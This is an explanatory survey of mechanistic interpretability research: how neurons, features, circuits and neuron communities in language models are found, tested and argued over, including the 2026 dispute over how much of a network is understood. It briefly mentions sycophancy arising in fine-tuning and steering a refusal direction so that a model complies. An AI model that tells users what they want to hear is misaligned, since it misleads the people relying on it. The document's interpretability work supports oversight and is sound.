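# Unexplained modules in trained neural networks: how they are found, compared and characterised

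## What is a module in a trained network, and when does it count as unexplained?

A neural network is a program that turns an input into an output through long chains of simple arithmetic. The network's weights are the numbers that determine this arithmetic. Training sets them by running the network on many examples and repeatedly adjusting the weights towards values that give better outputs. Large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have billions of weights, and nobody writes them by hand or decides in advance what any one of them is for. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on network internals, says that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) adds that in almost all cases developers do not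 understand the mechanisms behind the capabilities that training produces.

A developer can print out every number in a model at every moment and still not know what a given part does. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out. Sharkey and colleagues compare the work to reverse engineering an engine by breaking it into parts, forming a hypothesis about what each part does, and then testing those hypotheses.

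"Module" here means any part of a network that researchers study as a unit, whatever its size. A module is unexplained if it is active or training has changed it, but nobody has a tested explanation of its function. "Unexplained module" is a description rather than an established term. Researchers refer to neurons, features, latents, circuits or neuron communities, depending on how they divide the network.

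### One step of a transformer

All modern large language models use the transformer, a design from 2017 that produces text one token at a time. A token is a short string of characters that may not mean anything on its own. *Understanding Large Language Models* (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026) gives the example of "unhappiness", which a common tokenizer splits into "un", "h" and "appiness" and replaces with the numbers 359, 71 and 66291. For each number, the model looks up the token's embedding, a list of numbers learned in training.

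The embedding is the starting state of the residual stream, a list of numbers for each token. Each layer reads from this list and adds to it twice.

The first kind of module is the attention head. At each position, a head computes a query, a key and a value from the stream, each a short list of numbers. It compares the query at the current position with the keys at earlier positions, converts the matches into proportions that sum to one, and adds up the values in those proportions. This carries information from one position to another. Keller and Eisenmann give the example of the word "bat". Its list of numbers might at first reflect both sport and animals, then lose the animal part after attention if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

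The second addition comes from the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), which works on each position separately. It multiplies the stream by a matrix to get a much longer list, passes each entry through a simple nonlinear function (such as one that turns negative numbers into zero), and multiplies by a second matrix to get back to the original length. The entries of the longer list are the neurons. A neuron's value on a given input is its activation, a word also used for the list of numbers that a head or a layer produces.

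Leaving out a rescaling step, each layer therefore does this:

new stream = old stream + attention output + MLP output

After the last layer, one more matrix converts the stream at the final position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and a function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities. The model picks a token, appends it to the text and starts again.

The final residual stream is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of every attention head and MLP, so interpretability researchers can delete one term and observe the effect. Deleting a term also changes the outputs of later layers, because they take the altered stream as input.

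### Parts by design and parts by training

Layers, heads and neurons exist before training starts, because the architecture fixes their number and connections. Other modules form only through training, such as a group of neurons that act together or a direction in activation space. If the residual stream holds 4,000 numbers, its state is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and a direction is a fixed pattern of proportions across those numbers. For any input, a researcher can compute a single number that measures how far the state extends along the direction. Researchers call a direction a feature when it tracks some property of the input or of the model's own state, and the model's behaviour depends on it.

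There is no reason for learned modules to line up with architectural ones. Training scores only the model's predictions, so a function spread across parts of three heads in two layers does as well as the same function in one head. No coordinate in the residual stream is special either, since one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that read from it and write to it, and have the same model. Single MLP neurons have a better claim to be natural units because the nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. Even so, Sharkey and colleagues conclude that networks do not divide naturally into neurons, heads or layers, because heads, like neurons, respond to several things and some representations seem to span layers. The components that carry out an algorithm can also change during training while the algorithm persists, according to work cited by Barez and colleagues.

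This first became a practical problem with neurons. If a neuron fired only on the word "blue", and raising or lowering its activation shifted the model towards or away from talk of blue things, it would be fair to say that the neuron represents blue. Many neurons are not like that. A polysemantic neuron responds strongly to two or more concepts that look unrelated to a person, and in Barez and colleagues' definition, intervening on it changes behaviour connected with each of them. No single label fits such a neuron, though researchers still disagree about how easy neurons are to interpret overall.

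The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more features than it has dimensions. In a plane, only two directions can be at right angles. Three features can still share the plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart, but switching one on at strength 1 then registers as −0.5 on each of the other two. A space with thousands of dimensions has room for a vast number of directions that are nearly at right angles, so the interference stays small as long as few features are active at once. Each neuron then takes part in many features, which makes it polysemantic. Superposition is still a hypothesis about large language models, and Barez and colleagues point out that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

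If superposition does hold, one should look for the directions and not the neurons, and the sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the most popular tool for doing so. It is a second, small network that learns to rewrite the first network's activations. An encoder turns an activation *h* into a much longer list *z*, most of whose entries are zero, and a decoder rebuilds *h* as a sum of dictionary directions, one for each nonzero entry. In the standard version, training minimises

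(error in rebuilding *h*)² + λ × (sum of the entries of *z*)

where λ sets how heavily the second term counts, and so how few entries the SAE may use. Each entry in the dictionary is a latent. The hope is that latents match features, but nothing guarantees it. The rebuilding is never exact, and Sharkey and colleagues cite evidence that the leftover error has structure of its own, so an SAE may be missing something systematic. What it finds also depends on its training text: SAEs trained on ordinary pretraining data generally lacked a good latent for refusing harmful requests, while SAEs trained on chat transcripts had one.

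### Removing, pushing and measuring

Three tools come up in nearly every test of what a module does. Ablation removes the module's contribution, for example by setting it to zero, and the researcher observes what changes. Steering adds a direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs:

steered activation = *h* + α*v*

where *v* is the direction and α the strength of the push. Either way the researcher needs to say how much the output changed, and since the output is a set of probabilities, the common yardstick is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the distribution before, P, and the distribution after, Q:

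KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

where the sum runs over all possible outcomes x. Say a model answers "yes" with probability 0.9 and "no" with 0.1, and that after an ablation it gives each 0.5. With natural logarithms the divergence is 0.9 · log(1.8) + 0.1 · log(0.2), or about 0.37. Had the ablation changed nothing, it would be zero. The order matters: with P and Q exchanged, the same two distributions give about 0.51.

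### Four levels of knowledge about a module

People who say that they understand part of a network can mean quite different things. It helps to sort such claims into four levels.

| Level | What someone knows | What is still unexplained |
|---|---|---|
| Active | The module responds to some inputs, or training changed it | Its function |
| Described | Which inputs excite it | Whether the model makes any use of it |
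| Tested | What happens to the output when someone removes or amplifies it | How it has that effect |
| Traced | The computation, step by step | Behaviour outside the cases studied |

Much of what researchers find in networks is only known to be active. In *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) used a crosscoder (an SAE trained on two models at once) to compare a version of Claude with the model it was developed from. They could not immediately interpret most of the features that appeared in only one of the two models.

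Researchers usually describe a module by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and looking for what they have in common. Even a good description can be misleading about the module's function. For example, researchers can often train a simple classifier to identify a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a layer's activations. But the property may be left over from earlier processing that later layers don't use.

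Tests only partly settle that question, because different tests can give different answers. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) reports a feature in Meta's model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that the researchers labelled "American exceptionalism". Amplifying it moved the model from balanced answers to strong assertions of American superiority, but suppressing it had no notable effect. Amplifying the feature is evidently enough to produce the behaviour, but these results don't establish whether the model ordinarily relies on it. It may do so despite the null result, since networks often have redundant routes to the same output.

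The standard example of a computation that researchers have traced is the induction circuit, which continues repeated sequences. Given the text A B C A B, it predicts C. Barez and colleagues describe how this works in a two-layer model with attention heads and no MLPs. A head in the first layer copies information about each token to the position after it, so the position of C holds information about B. At the second B, a head in the second layer attends to the position that holds this information and raises the probability of C as the next token. Ablating heads of this kind damages the model's ability to learn from its context, as expected from this account. The same principle holds in larger models, but the mechanism is more complicated, and the two-layer account may not cover it.

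The direction for refusal shows that a module can reach one level without reaching the next. Arditi and colleagues (2024), whose work Barez and colleagues use as an example, averaged a model's residual stream over prompts that it refuses and over matched prompts that it answers, then took the difference. Pushing the activations along this direction makes the model refuse, and pushing them the opposite way makes it comply. The direction is therefore active, has a description and has passed a causal test, but it has not been traced. The experiment does not show how the model identifies a request as harmful or whether it also represents refusal elsewhere, and the push may disturb several other features at the same time.

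Researchers also don't always reach the levels in order. An ablation can show that a head matters a great deal before anyone knows what activates it. Because "unexplained" means something different at each level, a claim that most of a network is unexplained may be true if it means that most computations haven't been traced, but false if it means that most modules haven't been described. By the definition given at the start, the unexplained modules are those at the levels "active" and "described". The refusal direction is better called partly explained.

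### Fine-tuning and model diffing

In the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token in a huge body of text. Developers then fine-tune the resulting base model, which means training it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. *Diff Mining* (2026) calls fine-tuning the gold standard for refining a model's existing behaviours and inducing new ones. It teaches a model to follow instructions, to answer in ways that human raters prefer and to reason at length before answering. Barez and colleagues note that many worrying behaviours also arise at this stage, including sycophancy, which is telling users what they want to hear.

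That makes the change between the two models a natural thing to study. Programmers do something similar when they review an update to a program. In Anthropic's example, a "diff" tool lists the 50 lines that changed in a program of a million, and the reviewer reads only those. Model diffing compares two networks in the same way, looking for differences inside them or in what they do. This would save little work if fine-tuning changed the whole network, but Lindsey and colleagues hope that the changes are few and the rest is mostly intact. They cite several results that suggest this, including the finding that SAEs trained on a base model largely still work on its fine-tuned version.

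Lindsey and colleagues say that the Clarity team at OpenAI, an interpretability group led by Chris Olah, first articulated the problem of model diffing in 2018. The phrase appears in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety*, a post of 1 November 2019 by the researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2019), which describes a way of systematically comparing models to determine what differs "from the point of view of high-level concepts and abstractions". Olah commented that the post was a pretty accurate account of his views. The wiki on the discussion site LessWrong credits Hubinger's post with introducing the phrase and the 2024 note by Lindsey and colleagues with popularising it. The two accounts are compatible, since the post presents model diffing as something the Clarity team was already working on.

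The term "model diffing" has since broadened. Its narrow sense, which the wiki entry also records, covers only the internal changes that fine-tuning makes. Anthropic applies the term to pairs of models with different architectures and makers. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) includes methods that don't examine the models' internals and instead have a language model describe how their answers differ.

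Unlike a software diff, which might return 50 lines of code that a programmer can read, a diff of two networks returns more numbers. A module found this way is at first known only to be active, and still has to be described and tested. According to Anthropic, a single diff can turn up thousands of features, of which perhaps only a small fraction correspond to a meaningful risk.

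## How much of a modern network is still unexplained?

Estimates of how much researchers understand about a large language model range from less than 0.01% to more than 90%, mostly because people measure different things. Some count the neurons they can describe well. Others measure how much of the model's performance remains when an explanation replaces the real activations. The lowest figure refers to a model's inner workings as a whole.

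### Low figures from 2023 and 2024

In 2023, single neurons looked almost impossible to interpret. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, researchers at Anthropic scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a rubric that went up to 14. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The same year, a project at OpenAI used one language model to explain the neurons of another, and found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure. Nick Cammarata, who started the OpenAI project and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, cites both figures in his October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. He now thinks they gave the field the wrong idea.

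An explanation of a neuron can score low because the neuron responds to unrelated things or because the explanation is poor. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) gives two further reasons the field moved on from neurons: studies listed neurons without stating a threshold, and readings from one study didn't carry over to the next. Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders (SAEs) instead.

SAEs also leave part of a network unexplained, because they never rebuild the activations exactly. Researchers can measure the effect of this error by running the model with the SAE's version of the activations in place of the real ones. Later layers then lack whatever the SAE missed, and the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, goes up. Bushnaq (2024) estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that inserting one of the best SAEs of the time at a single layer usually made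 a model no better than one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Studying circuits requires SAEs at several layers, which may raise the loss further.

Bushnaq thought that few people outside the field realised this, partly because papers reported the damage on a flattering scale. A common measure is

loss recovered = (loss with the layer deleted − loss with the SAE) / (loss with the layer deleted − normal loss)

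If the normal loss is 2.0, deleting the layer raises it to 10.0, and inserting the SAE raises it to 2.4, then the SAE recovers 7.6 / 8.0, or 95%. The percentage is this high only because deleting a whole layer is so destructive. A model with a loss of 2.4 may still be far weaker than one with a loss of 2.0. In reply to Bushnaq, the researcher Leo Gao agreed that the measure gives misleadingly big numbers. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also found the point plausible, but cautioned that it's hard to find the right curve for converting a given model's loss into an amount of computing power.

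### Cammarata's audit of neurons

Cammarata's essay describes preliminary audits of the neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba. He estimates that roughly 90% of its "neuron poles" have one main job, though many of these also respond to a few closely related things. About 7% do two related jobs, and he and his colleagues don't yet understand the remaining 2–4%. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of weights.

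Poles exist because neurons in current models are slightly more complicated than the ones described earlier, which could only be zero or positive. Leaving out details, a neuron in Qwen or Llama computes

activation = SiLU(gate) × up

where "gate" and "up" are two different weighted sums of the residual stream. SiLU is a smooth function that leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The gate therefore controls whether the neuron is on, while "up" can make the result positive or negative. The neuron adds its activation, multiplied by a fixed list of numbers, to the residual stream, so a negative activation pushes the stream in exactly the opposite direction from a positive one. In the definition of inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a pole is one of these two signs.

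Counting by pole makes the result look somewhat better than counting by neuron would. A neuron that does one job when positive and an unrelated one when negative has two clean poles. If a neuron's two poles were independent and 90% of poles had one main job, only 81% of neurons would have one main job on each side. The number of unexplained poles is also large. Qwen3-32B has 64 layers of 25,600 neurons, or about 3.3 million poles, so the unexplained 2–4% is between 65,000 and 130,000 poles.

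Much of Cammarata's argument concerns InceptionV1, an older image classifier. The best-known polysemantic neuron comes from this network and responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Media Monitor* (2026), a digest of an article in MIT Technology Review, reports his new interpretation that the neuron was responding to a V shape that cats and cars share. If he is right, the neuron always detected a single feature, and researchers had described it at the wrong level.

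In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a second classic example in the same network, a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread across a set of dog neurons. They interpreted this as superposition, with the network storing "car" wherever it had spare room so that later neurons could read it back out. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads that combination. He also knows of no other published circuit with this structure, which is surprising if networks normally store features in superposition.

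Cammarata then retrained InceptionV1 with later improvements to the architecture, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were interpretable, whereas 99–100% are easy to interpret in the improved version. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, which tests superposition's prediction that a network short of neurons will use the same neuron for unrelated things. He found instead that the neurons of smaller networks covered broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each. Africa (2026), in *David Africa's Shortform*, notes two related findings from the essay: layers that Cammarata forced down to very few neurons seemed to stay interpretable, and SAEs mostly found copies of neurons the network already had. The retraining results are the most persuasive part of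 the case, although they come from an image model and may not apply to language models.

Cammarata proposes an explanation for the remaining mixtures, which he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts to detect things related to what it already detects, then things related to those. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Somebody who saw only the finished neuron might well call it polysemantic, because the letters and the phrase seem unrelated without that history. The limits of this explanation are less clear, since a long enough chain of associations could connect almost any two things, and the category of "related jobs" could grow to cover cases that a sceptic would call arbitrary.

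Cammarata is wary of the 90% figure. It varies with the layer, with what counts as "one thing" (for example, whether closely related idioms in two languages count together), and with whether weak activations are included. A neuron for Donald Trump also responds weakly to MAGA hats and to people around Trump, and a neuron for the Titanic responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. The software also made mistakes. It listed seemingly unrelated functions for the Titanic neuron, but these often turned out to be predictions that the next word was "boat". The software missed this because it used only the preceding text. In the sets of neurons that Cammarata examined more closely, about 97% were free of arbitrary mixtures when only strong activations were counted, but he warns that these samples are small. He would have preferred to give no overall score, but kept one because early reviewers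 felt unanchored without it.

### Can researchers ignore weak activations?

If weak activations hardly matter to the model, it is fair to judge a neuron by its strong ones. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, tested this in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. When they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero on every pass through the model, the loss rose by only 2.9%.

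They also asked how many jobs a neuron has, but they defined a job by its place in the computation: which earlier neurons switch it on, and which later ones use its output. By this measure most neurons have either a single job or one that far outweighs the others in its effect. Some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Finally, AI agents wrote a short description of each neuron that they studied, and other tests checked how much one could predict from it:

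- Given only the description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, as against random text.
- The team removed a neuron and put back the activations that a model had predicted from the description. For strong activations, this undid 73% of the damage that it was possible to undo.
- From the description alone, a model could write text that made the neuron fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

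The 95% is less impressive than it sounds because random text rarely touches on a neuron's subject, so even a vague description would do well. The 73% comes from a much harder test, which requires the right activation on each token. It leaves more than a quarter of the effect unexplained for neurons taken one at a time.

inneratom-ai repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. Dense models, which have no experts and use all their neurons on every token, needed far more of them. The share that a model had to keep fell as models grew, from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest. Since the larger model has 36 times as many neurons, the number needed for each token still rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even for the model that Goodfire tested, the choice of what to count matters. Tigges and colleagues left one expert that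 is always on out of the pruning, and with its neurons included they had kept about 18% of the active neurons, not 7.8%.

These results weaken the case for setting aside weak activations in dense models such as Qwen3-32B. They don't directly test whether 90% of poles have one main job, and a labelling study to check that claim was still to come when inneratom-ai posted the results in late November 2026. Bushnaq's caution about SAEs also applies to the 2.9% loss figure, because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large drop in ability.

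### Evidence from outside Goodfire

Other groups have found independently that neurons make better units than most people thought. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B choose the right verb, such as "are" after "The parents". They ranked neurons by their estimated effect on the choice, kept the top few, and fixed all the others at their average activation. The score for each circuit was the model's preference for the right verb over the wrong one, and they converted it to a scale:

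faithfulness = (score with only the circuit active − score with every neuron averaged) / (score of the full model − score with every neuron averaged)

A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit does everything the full model does on this task. The reverse test averages out the circuit and leaves the rest of the neurons alone, which should bring the scaled score to 0. A circuit of about 200 of the model's roughly 460,000 neurons came close to perfect on both tests. SAE circuits of similar size did no better.

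Earlier comparisons favoured SAEs partly because researchers used the MLP's output after its second matrix, where no coordinate is special. Arora and colleagues used the neurons' activations before that matrix, and this alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller. A better method of estimating each neuron's effect closed the rest of the gap with SAEs. Using neurons also avoids the error an SAE introduces when it reconstructs activations.

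In a second case, the model had to name the capital of the state containing a given city. The team found small groups of neurons that represented the intermediate step from city to state, and steering these neurons could change the answer. This comes close to the level called "traced" earlier, though only for one kind of question.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, studied how neurons affect the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct pushes the model towards the word "John" both on prompts about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and on prompts about the author of a Gospel. Judged by its inputs alone, it looks polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. That figure doesn't include neurons adding one concept in one context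 and an unrelated one in another.

Results from practical tests are more mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers found that neurons steer models about as well as trained methods do, but usually detect harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

There are also counterexamples, at least in small models. *DUNE* (2026), which presents a method for splitting neurons into more specific parts, shows three neurons from Gemma 3 270M. One responds to chemical, biological and software-related passages, and another to mathematical notation and everyday prose. The second neuron's description scored 0.93 in an automatic test, so a high score doesn't prove that a neuron has one meaning. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) compares a transformer designed to have few active neurons with an ordinary one of equal loss. A language model described 100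 random neurons, then used each description to guess whether the neuron would be active on new examples. It was right 86.6% of the time for the sparse transformer, a relative improvement of 43%, which implies about 61% for the ordinary one. Random guessing would score 50%.

An average of 61% is hard to reconcile with 90% of poles having a single function, but the two tests differ in almost every respect. GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model, wrote those descriptions from a neuron's strongest examples, while Goodfire used agents that could run experiments. Better tools probably account for part of the rise since 2023, and differences between the models might too. Applying one method to both old and new models would show how much of the improvement comes from each, but nobody has done this yet.

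### The objections

The essay drew strong criticism, which Media Monitor paraphrases from MIT Technology Review:

- Chris Potts of Stanford University said that it amounts to little more than a hunch and doesn't make the underlying problems any easier.
- Jacob Hilton, who works at the Alignment Research Center, put the share of a top model's inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01%. He also objected that the essay leaves the public with an unrealistic idea of the field.
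- Nanda found the work interesting but not a significant update to the big picture.

Cammarata conceded that some people have taken his claims too far. He said his findings aren't a full solution, and that it's still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Potts's remark about a hunch predates Goodfire's companion paper, which was published in November. That paper partly answers the remark, since it contains experiments that others can repeat, and inneratom-ai did repeat them. It does less to answer Potts's other point, that the hard problem is how thousands of neurons jointly produce an answer, and that knowing what each one responds to may not make this much easier to solve.

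Nanda's reaction fits the direction the DeepMind team had already taken. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 post, Nanda, Smith and colleagues explained that they had shifted from ambitious reverse engineering towards problems they could work on directly and measure progress on.

Media Monitor gives no calculation behind Hilton's 0.01%, so the figure is better read as an order of magnitude than as a measurement. The research programme at Hilton's organisation suggests how strict the underlying standard may be. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (Winer, 2026) describes the goal as estimating, from a model's mechanism, how likely it is to fail catastrophically, even if no test has produced such a failure. A list of neuron descriptions would be far from enough for this estimate, which also requires knowing how the parts combine, including on inputs nobody has tried.

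testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, presses a related point in reply to Goodfire. Researchers took up mechanistic interpretability partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in unfamiliar situations, so it matters which prompts they study the neurons on. A description that fits ordinary text may fail on exactly the unusual prompts that prompted the worry.

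Neurons are also only part of the network. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, largely agrees with Cammarata about neurons, arguing that superposition there would cause too much interference. But Linsefors expects something like superposition in the residual stream, where the need to compress is much greater. If that's right, the residual stream and the attention heads that move information through it would still be hard to interpret even if we could fully explain every neuron.

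### Do the figures contradict each other?

Side by side, the main figures have different denominators:

| Source | What the figure is a share of | Share explained |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI project, 2023 | Neurons | About 1.7% |
| Cammarata | Neuron poles in one model | Roughly 90% with one main job |
| Tigges and colleagues | Restorable damage from removing a neuron | 73% |
| Hilton | The inner workings of top models | Under 0.01% |

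The first two rows would conflict if they described the same models and tools, but the rows for Cammarata and Hilton don't have to. For example, a toy network with two layers of 100 neurons, where every neuron in the first layer feeds every neuron in the second, has 200 neurons and 10,000 connections. If researchers have good descriptions of 180 neurons, they can truthfully say that they have described 90% of the network.

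Now suppose that removing all 200 neurons would raise the loss by 10 units, and that the 20 neurons without a description account for 4 of them. The described neurons then account for the other 6 units, or 60% of the effect. If the descriptions reproduce only 73% of that, they restore 0.73 × 6, or about 4.4 units, which is 44% of the total. Finally, suppose the researchers have traced one of the 10,000 connections, or 0.01%, meaning that they know what passes along it and what the receiving neuron does with the information.

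So 90%, 60%, 44% and 0.01% can all be correct for the same network at the same time. The numbers are invented, and adding up the effects of neurons is a simplification, because neurons interact. In a real model, the undescribed neurons may also matter less than they do here. Tigges and colleagues found that the activations with the greatest effect are the ones they can describe most precisely. The gap between describing neurons and tracing connections is harder to close, because doubling the neurons in both layers would double the number of descriptions needed but quadruple the number of connections.

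The two sides do disagree about how much the descriptions help with the rest. Cammarata expects that once the neurons are readable, researchers can study circuits directly and quickly, with AI agents running the experiments. The results of Arora and colleagues support this for verb agreement and state capitals, where a few hundred neurons or fewer account for most of the effect. Nobody has shown the same for long reasoning or for deception, where the circuits may be much larger. Rare behaviour is another difficulty. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Cammarata could fairly count such a neuron as having one main job, but the second mode might matter more for the rare failures that concern Hilton's organisation.

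## How are modules found before anyone knows what they do?

Interpretability researchers often start from a behaviour, such as choosing the right verb form after a plural noun, and look for the neurons that produce it. This works only for behaviours someone has thought to study. To find other behaviours, researchers have to start from the network, look for parts that stand out, and then ask what those parts do. The search can be systematic or begin with an oddity someone happened to notice.

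### Grouping neurons that matter together

Shilov, Fel and colleagues at Goodfire searched Llama-3.1-8B for neuron communities, small groups of MLP neurons that matter together on many different prompts (*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, 2026). They ran the model on 10 million prompts, mostly from educational web pages, Wikipedia and mathematical text.

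They first scored how much each neuron contributed to the model's prediction at the end of each prompt:

score = | *h* × ∂ log p(ŷ) / ∂*h* |

Here *h* is the neuron's activation and ŷ is the model's most probable next token. The derivative measures how fast that token's log-probability changes with the activation. Multiplying it by *h* gives a rough estimate of how much the log-probability would change if the activation fell to zero. A neuron therefore scores highly only if it is active and the prediction is sensitive to it. In each layer, the team credited the five highest-scoring neurons.

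They checked the score against earlier work by Feucht and colleagues, who had found 28 neurons in one layer of the same model that carry out addition. The 40 neurons with the highest average scores on addition prompts included 17 of the 28. On questions about weekdays, which use some of the same neurons, the top 40 included 14 of 15.

The next step was to link neurons that earn credit on the same prompts. Neurons that earn credit often will coincide often by chance, so the team measured how far each pair exceeded chance:

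z = (shared prompts − shared prompts expected by chance) / standard deviation expected by chance

Suppose two neurons each receive credit on 10,000 of the 10 million prompts. They would share about 10 of these prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3. The team kept a link only if the overlap was at least 8 standard deviations above chance (z ≥ 8), or about 35 shared prompts in this example. They also required every linked pair to share at least five prompts.

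An algorithm called Leiden then split the resulting graph into communities. It looks for the split with the highest value of

Σ (total weight of the links inside a community − γ × number of pairs of neurons inside it)

where the sum runs over all communities and the weight of a link is its z-score. Each pair in a community costs γ, so a high γ gives small groups with strong links, and a low γ gives larger, looser ones. No single value suits every module. The team ran the algorithm at six values from 32 to 1,024, pooled the results and dropped any community with more than 128 neurons.

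The team removed 17 "always-on" neurons from the communities. Each ranked among the top five in its layer on more than 20% of prompts, so it was little help in isolating any one behaviour. The team left these neurons running during the sufficiency and layer-necessity tests.

### Testing the groups

This shows only that certain neurons tend to matter at the same time. To find out whether a group has a function of its own, the team ran three tests on a further 10 million prompts. Each test sets some neurons to zero at the last position of the prompt and measures the KL divergence between the model's predictions before and after.

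| Test | MLP neurons set to zero in the chosen layers | Result needed |
|---|---|---|
| Necessity | The community | KL of at least 0.7 |
| Sufficiency | All except the community and the always-on neurons | KL of at most 0.2 |
| Layer necessity | All except the always-on neurons | KL of at least 0.7 |

If the model starts out certain of one token, cutting that token's probability to 50% gives a KL divergence of 0.69 (using natural logarithms), and cutting it to 82% gives 0.20.

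The layer-necessity test guards against wrongly judging a group of neurons sufficient. On some prompts, zeroing all the neurons in a few of the layers hardly affects the prediction, so any group in those layers would look sufficient. A community did not have to pass in every layer it spans.

### Six neurons for "an"

One community makes the model follow "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", at 75%. With the community removed, the top prediction is "crucial", at 33%.

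The full community passed all three tests on 20,339 prompts, 99.7% of which end in "an". This shows that the community is specific to the article, but not how often the model depends on it after "an". Shilov and colleagues therefore sampled 8,000 prompts ending in "an", whether or not the community had passed on them, and focused on six of the community's neurons, spread over six layers that contain 86,016 neurons in total.

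Removing the six neurons gave a median KL divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. When the team kept only the six and four always-on neurons and removed the rest of the MLP neurons in those layers, the median was 0.053. On a small share of prompts, removing the six made little difference. Many of these prompts contain set phrases, such as "to give you an", where the model can presumably predict "example" by other means.

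The team then took 100 prompts on which the community passes and tried all 64 combinations of the six neurons, again with the other neurons in those layers removed. The mean KL divergence was 0.06 with all six present, 4.56 with none, and 0.68 with only the strongest. But removing any single neuron from the full set, including the strongest, left the divergence between 0.06 and 0.07. Removing the strongest and one particular other neuron raised it to 0.65, and removing a third as well raised it to 2.20.

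The six neurons contribute unequally to the same result, and several combinations of them are enough to produce it. The researchers call this redundant voting. A researcher who removed the six neurons one at a time would have concluded that none of them mattered.

Other communities have much less redundancy. One community of seven neurons helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text. Given a passage about malware that disguises itself as "Delta.exe", followed by advice that one "should check the", the model predicts "Delta" with near certainty. Without the community, it predicts "location". Removing a single neuron from this community raised the mean KL divergence from 0.05 to 7.37. The team suggests that the community may work alongside induction heads, the attention heads that continue repeated sequences, but hasn't tested this.

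By the levels set out earlier, both communities are tested but not traced.

### How much the communities cover

The search found thousands of communities. On 10.3% of the test prompts, at least one community passed all three tests in at least one layer. The share fell to 8.7% when a single community had to pass in at least four layers, and to 3.3% for at least twelve. When communities were limited to 16 neurons, the share for at least one layer was 6.7%.

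Some of this coverage could arise by chance. In a smaller run that used one million prompts to find communities, the team shuffled neurons between communities while keeping each community's size and layers the same. The shuffled groups covered 2.91% of prompts, compared with 9.94% for the real ones. A shuffled group can probably pass if it includes one neuron that is very influential on its own.

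In the same run, coverage depended heavily on the scoring formula. Communities built from the derivative alone covered 6.31%, while those built from activation alone covered 2.72%, slightly less than the shuffled groups. How strongly neurons fire is therefore a poor indicator of which ones work together.

A language model sorted the communities from one setting of γ into types. Communities for common phrases, such as "each other", made up 42.3% of the total. Another 19.5% suppress a particular word, such as "fraction", that the studied model would otherwise overuse. Communities for grammar were only 2.9% of the total, but they accounted for 15.3% of the prompts that any classified community explained, because grammar comes up often. Communities for retrieval and computation, which includes arithmetic, made up 3.7%. The researchers warn that these labels may be inaccurate or too broad.

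In the 10.3% figure, "explained" means that a small group of neurons can stand in for all the MLP neurons in certain layers. Every attention head and every other layer still runs as normal, so much of the computation on most of these prompts remains unexplained.

The other 89.7% of prompts may still use small, reusable groups that the method missed. It examines only the last position in a prompt, so it misses neurons that act earlier, such as any that process the numbers in "2+5=" before the model reaches the equals sign. At each value of γ, a neuron can belong to only one community, even if it contributes to several tasks. The training data may also contain too few examples of a rare behaviour to link its neurons. Alternatively, the computation may involve too many neurons for this approach to work. Coverage can't distinguish between these possibilities.

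### Neurons with large weights and almost no direct effect

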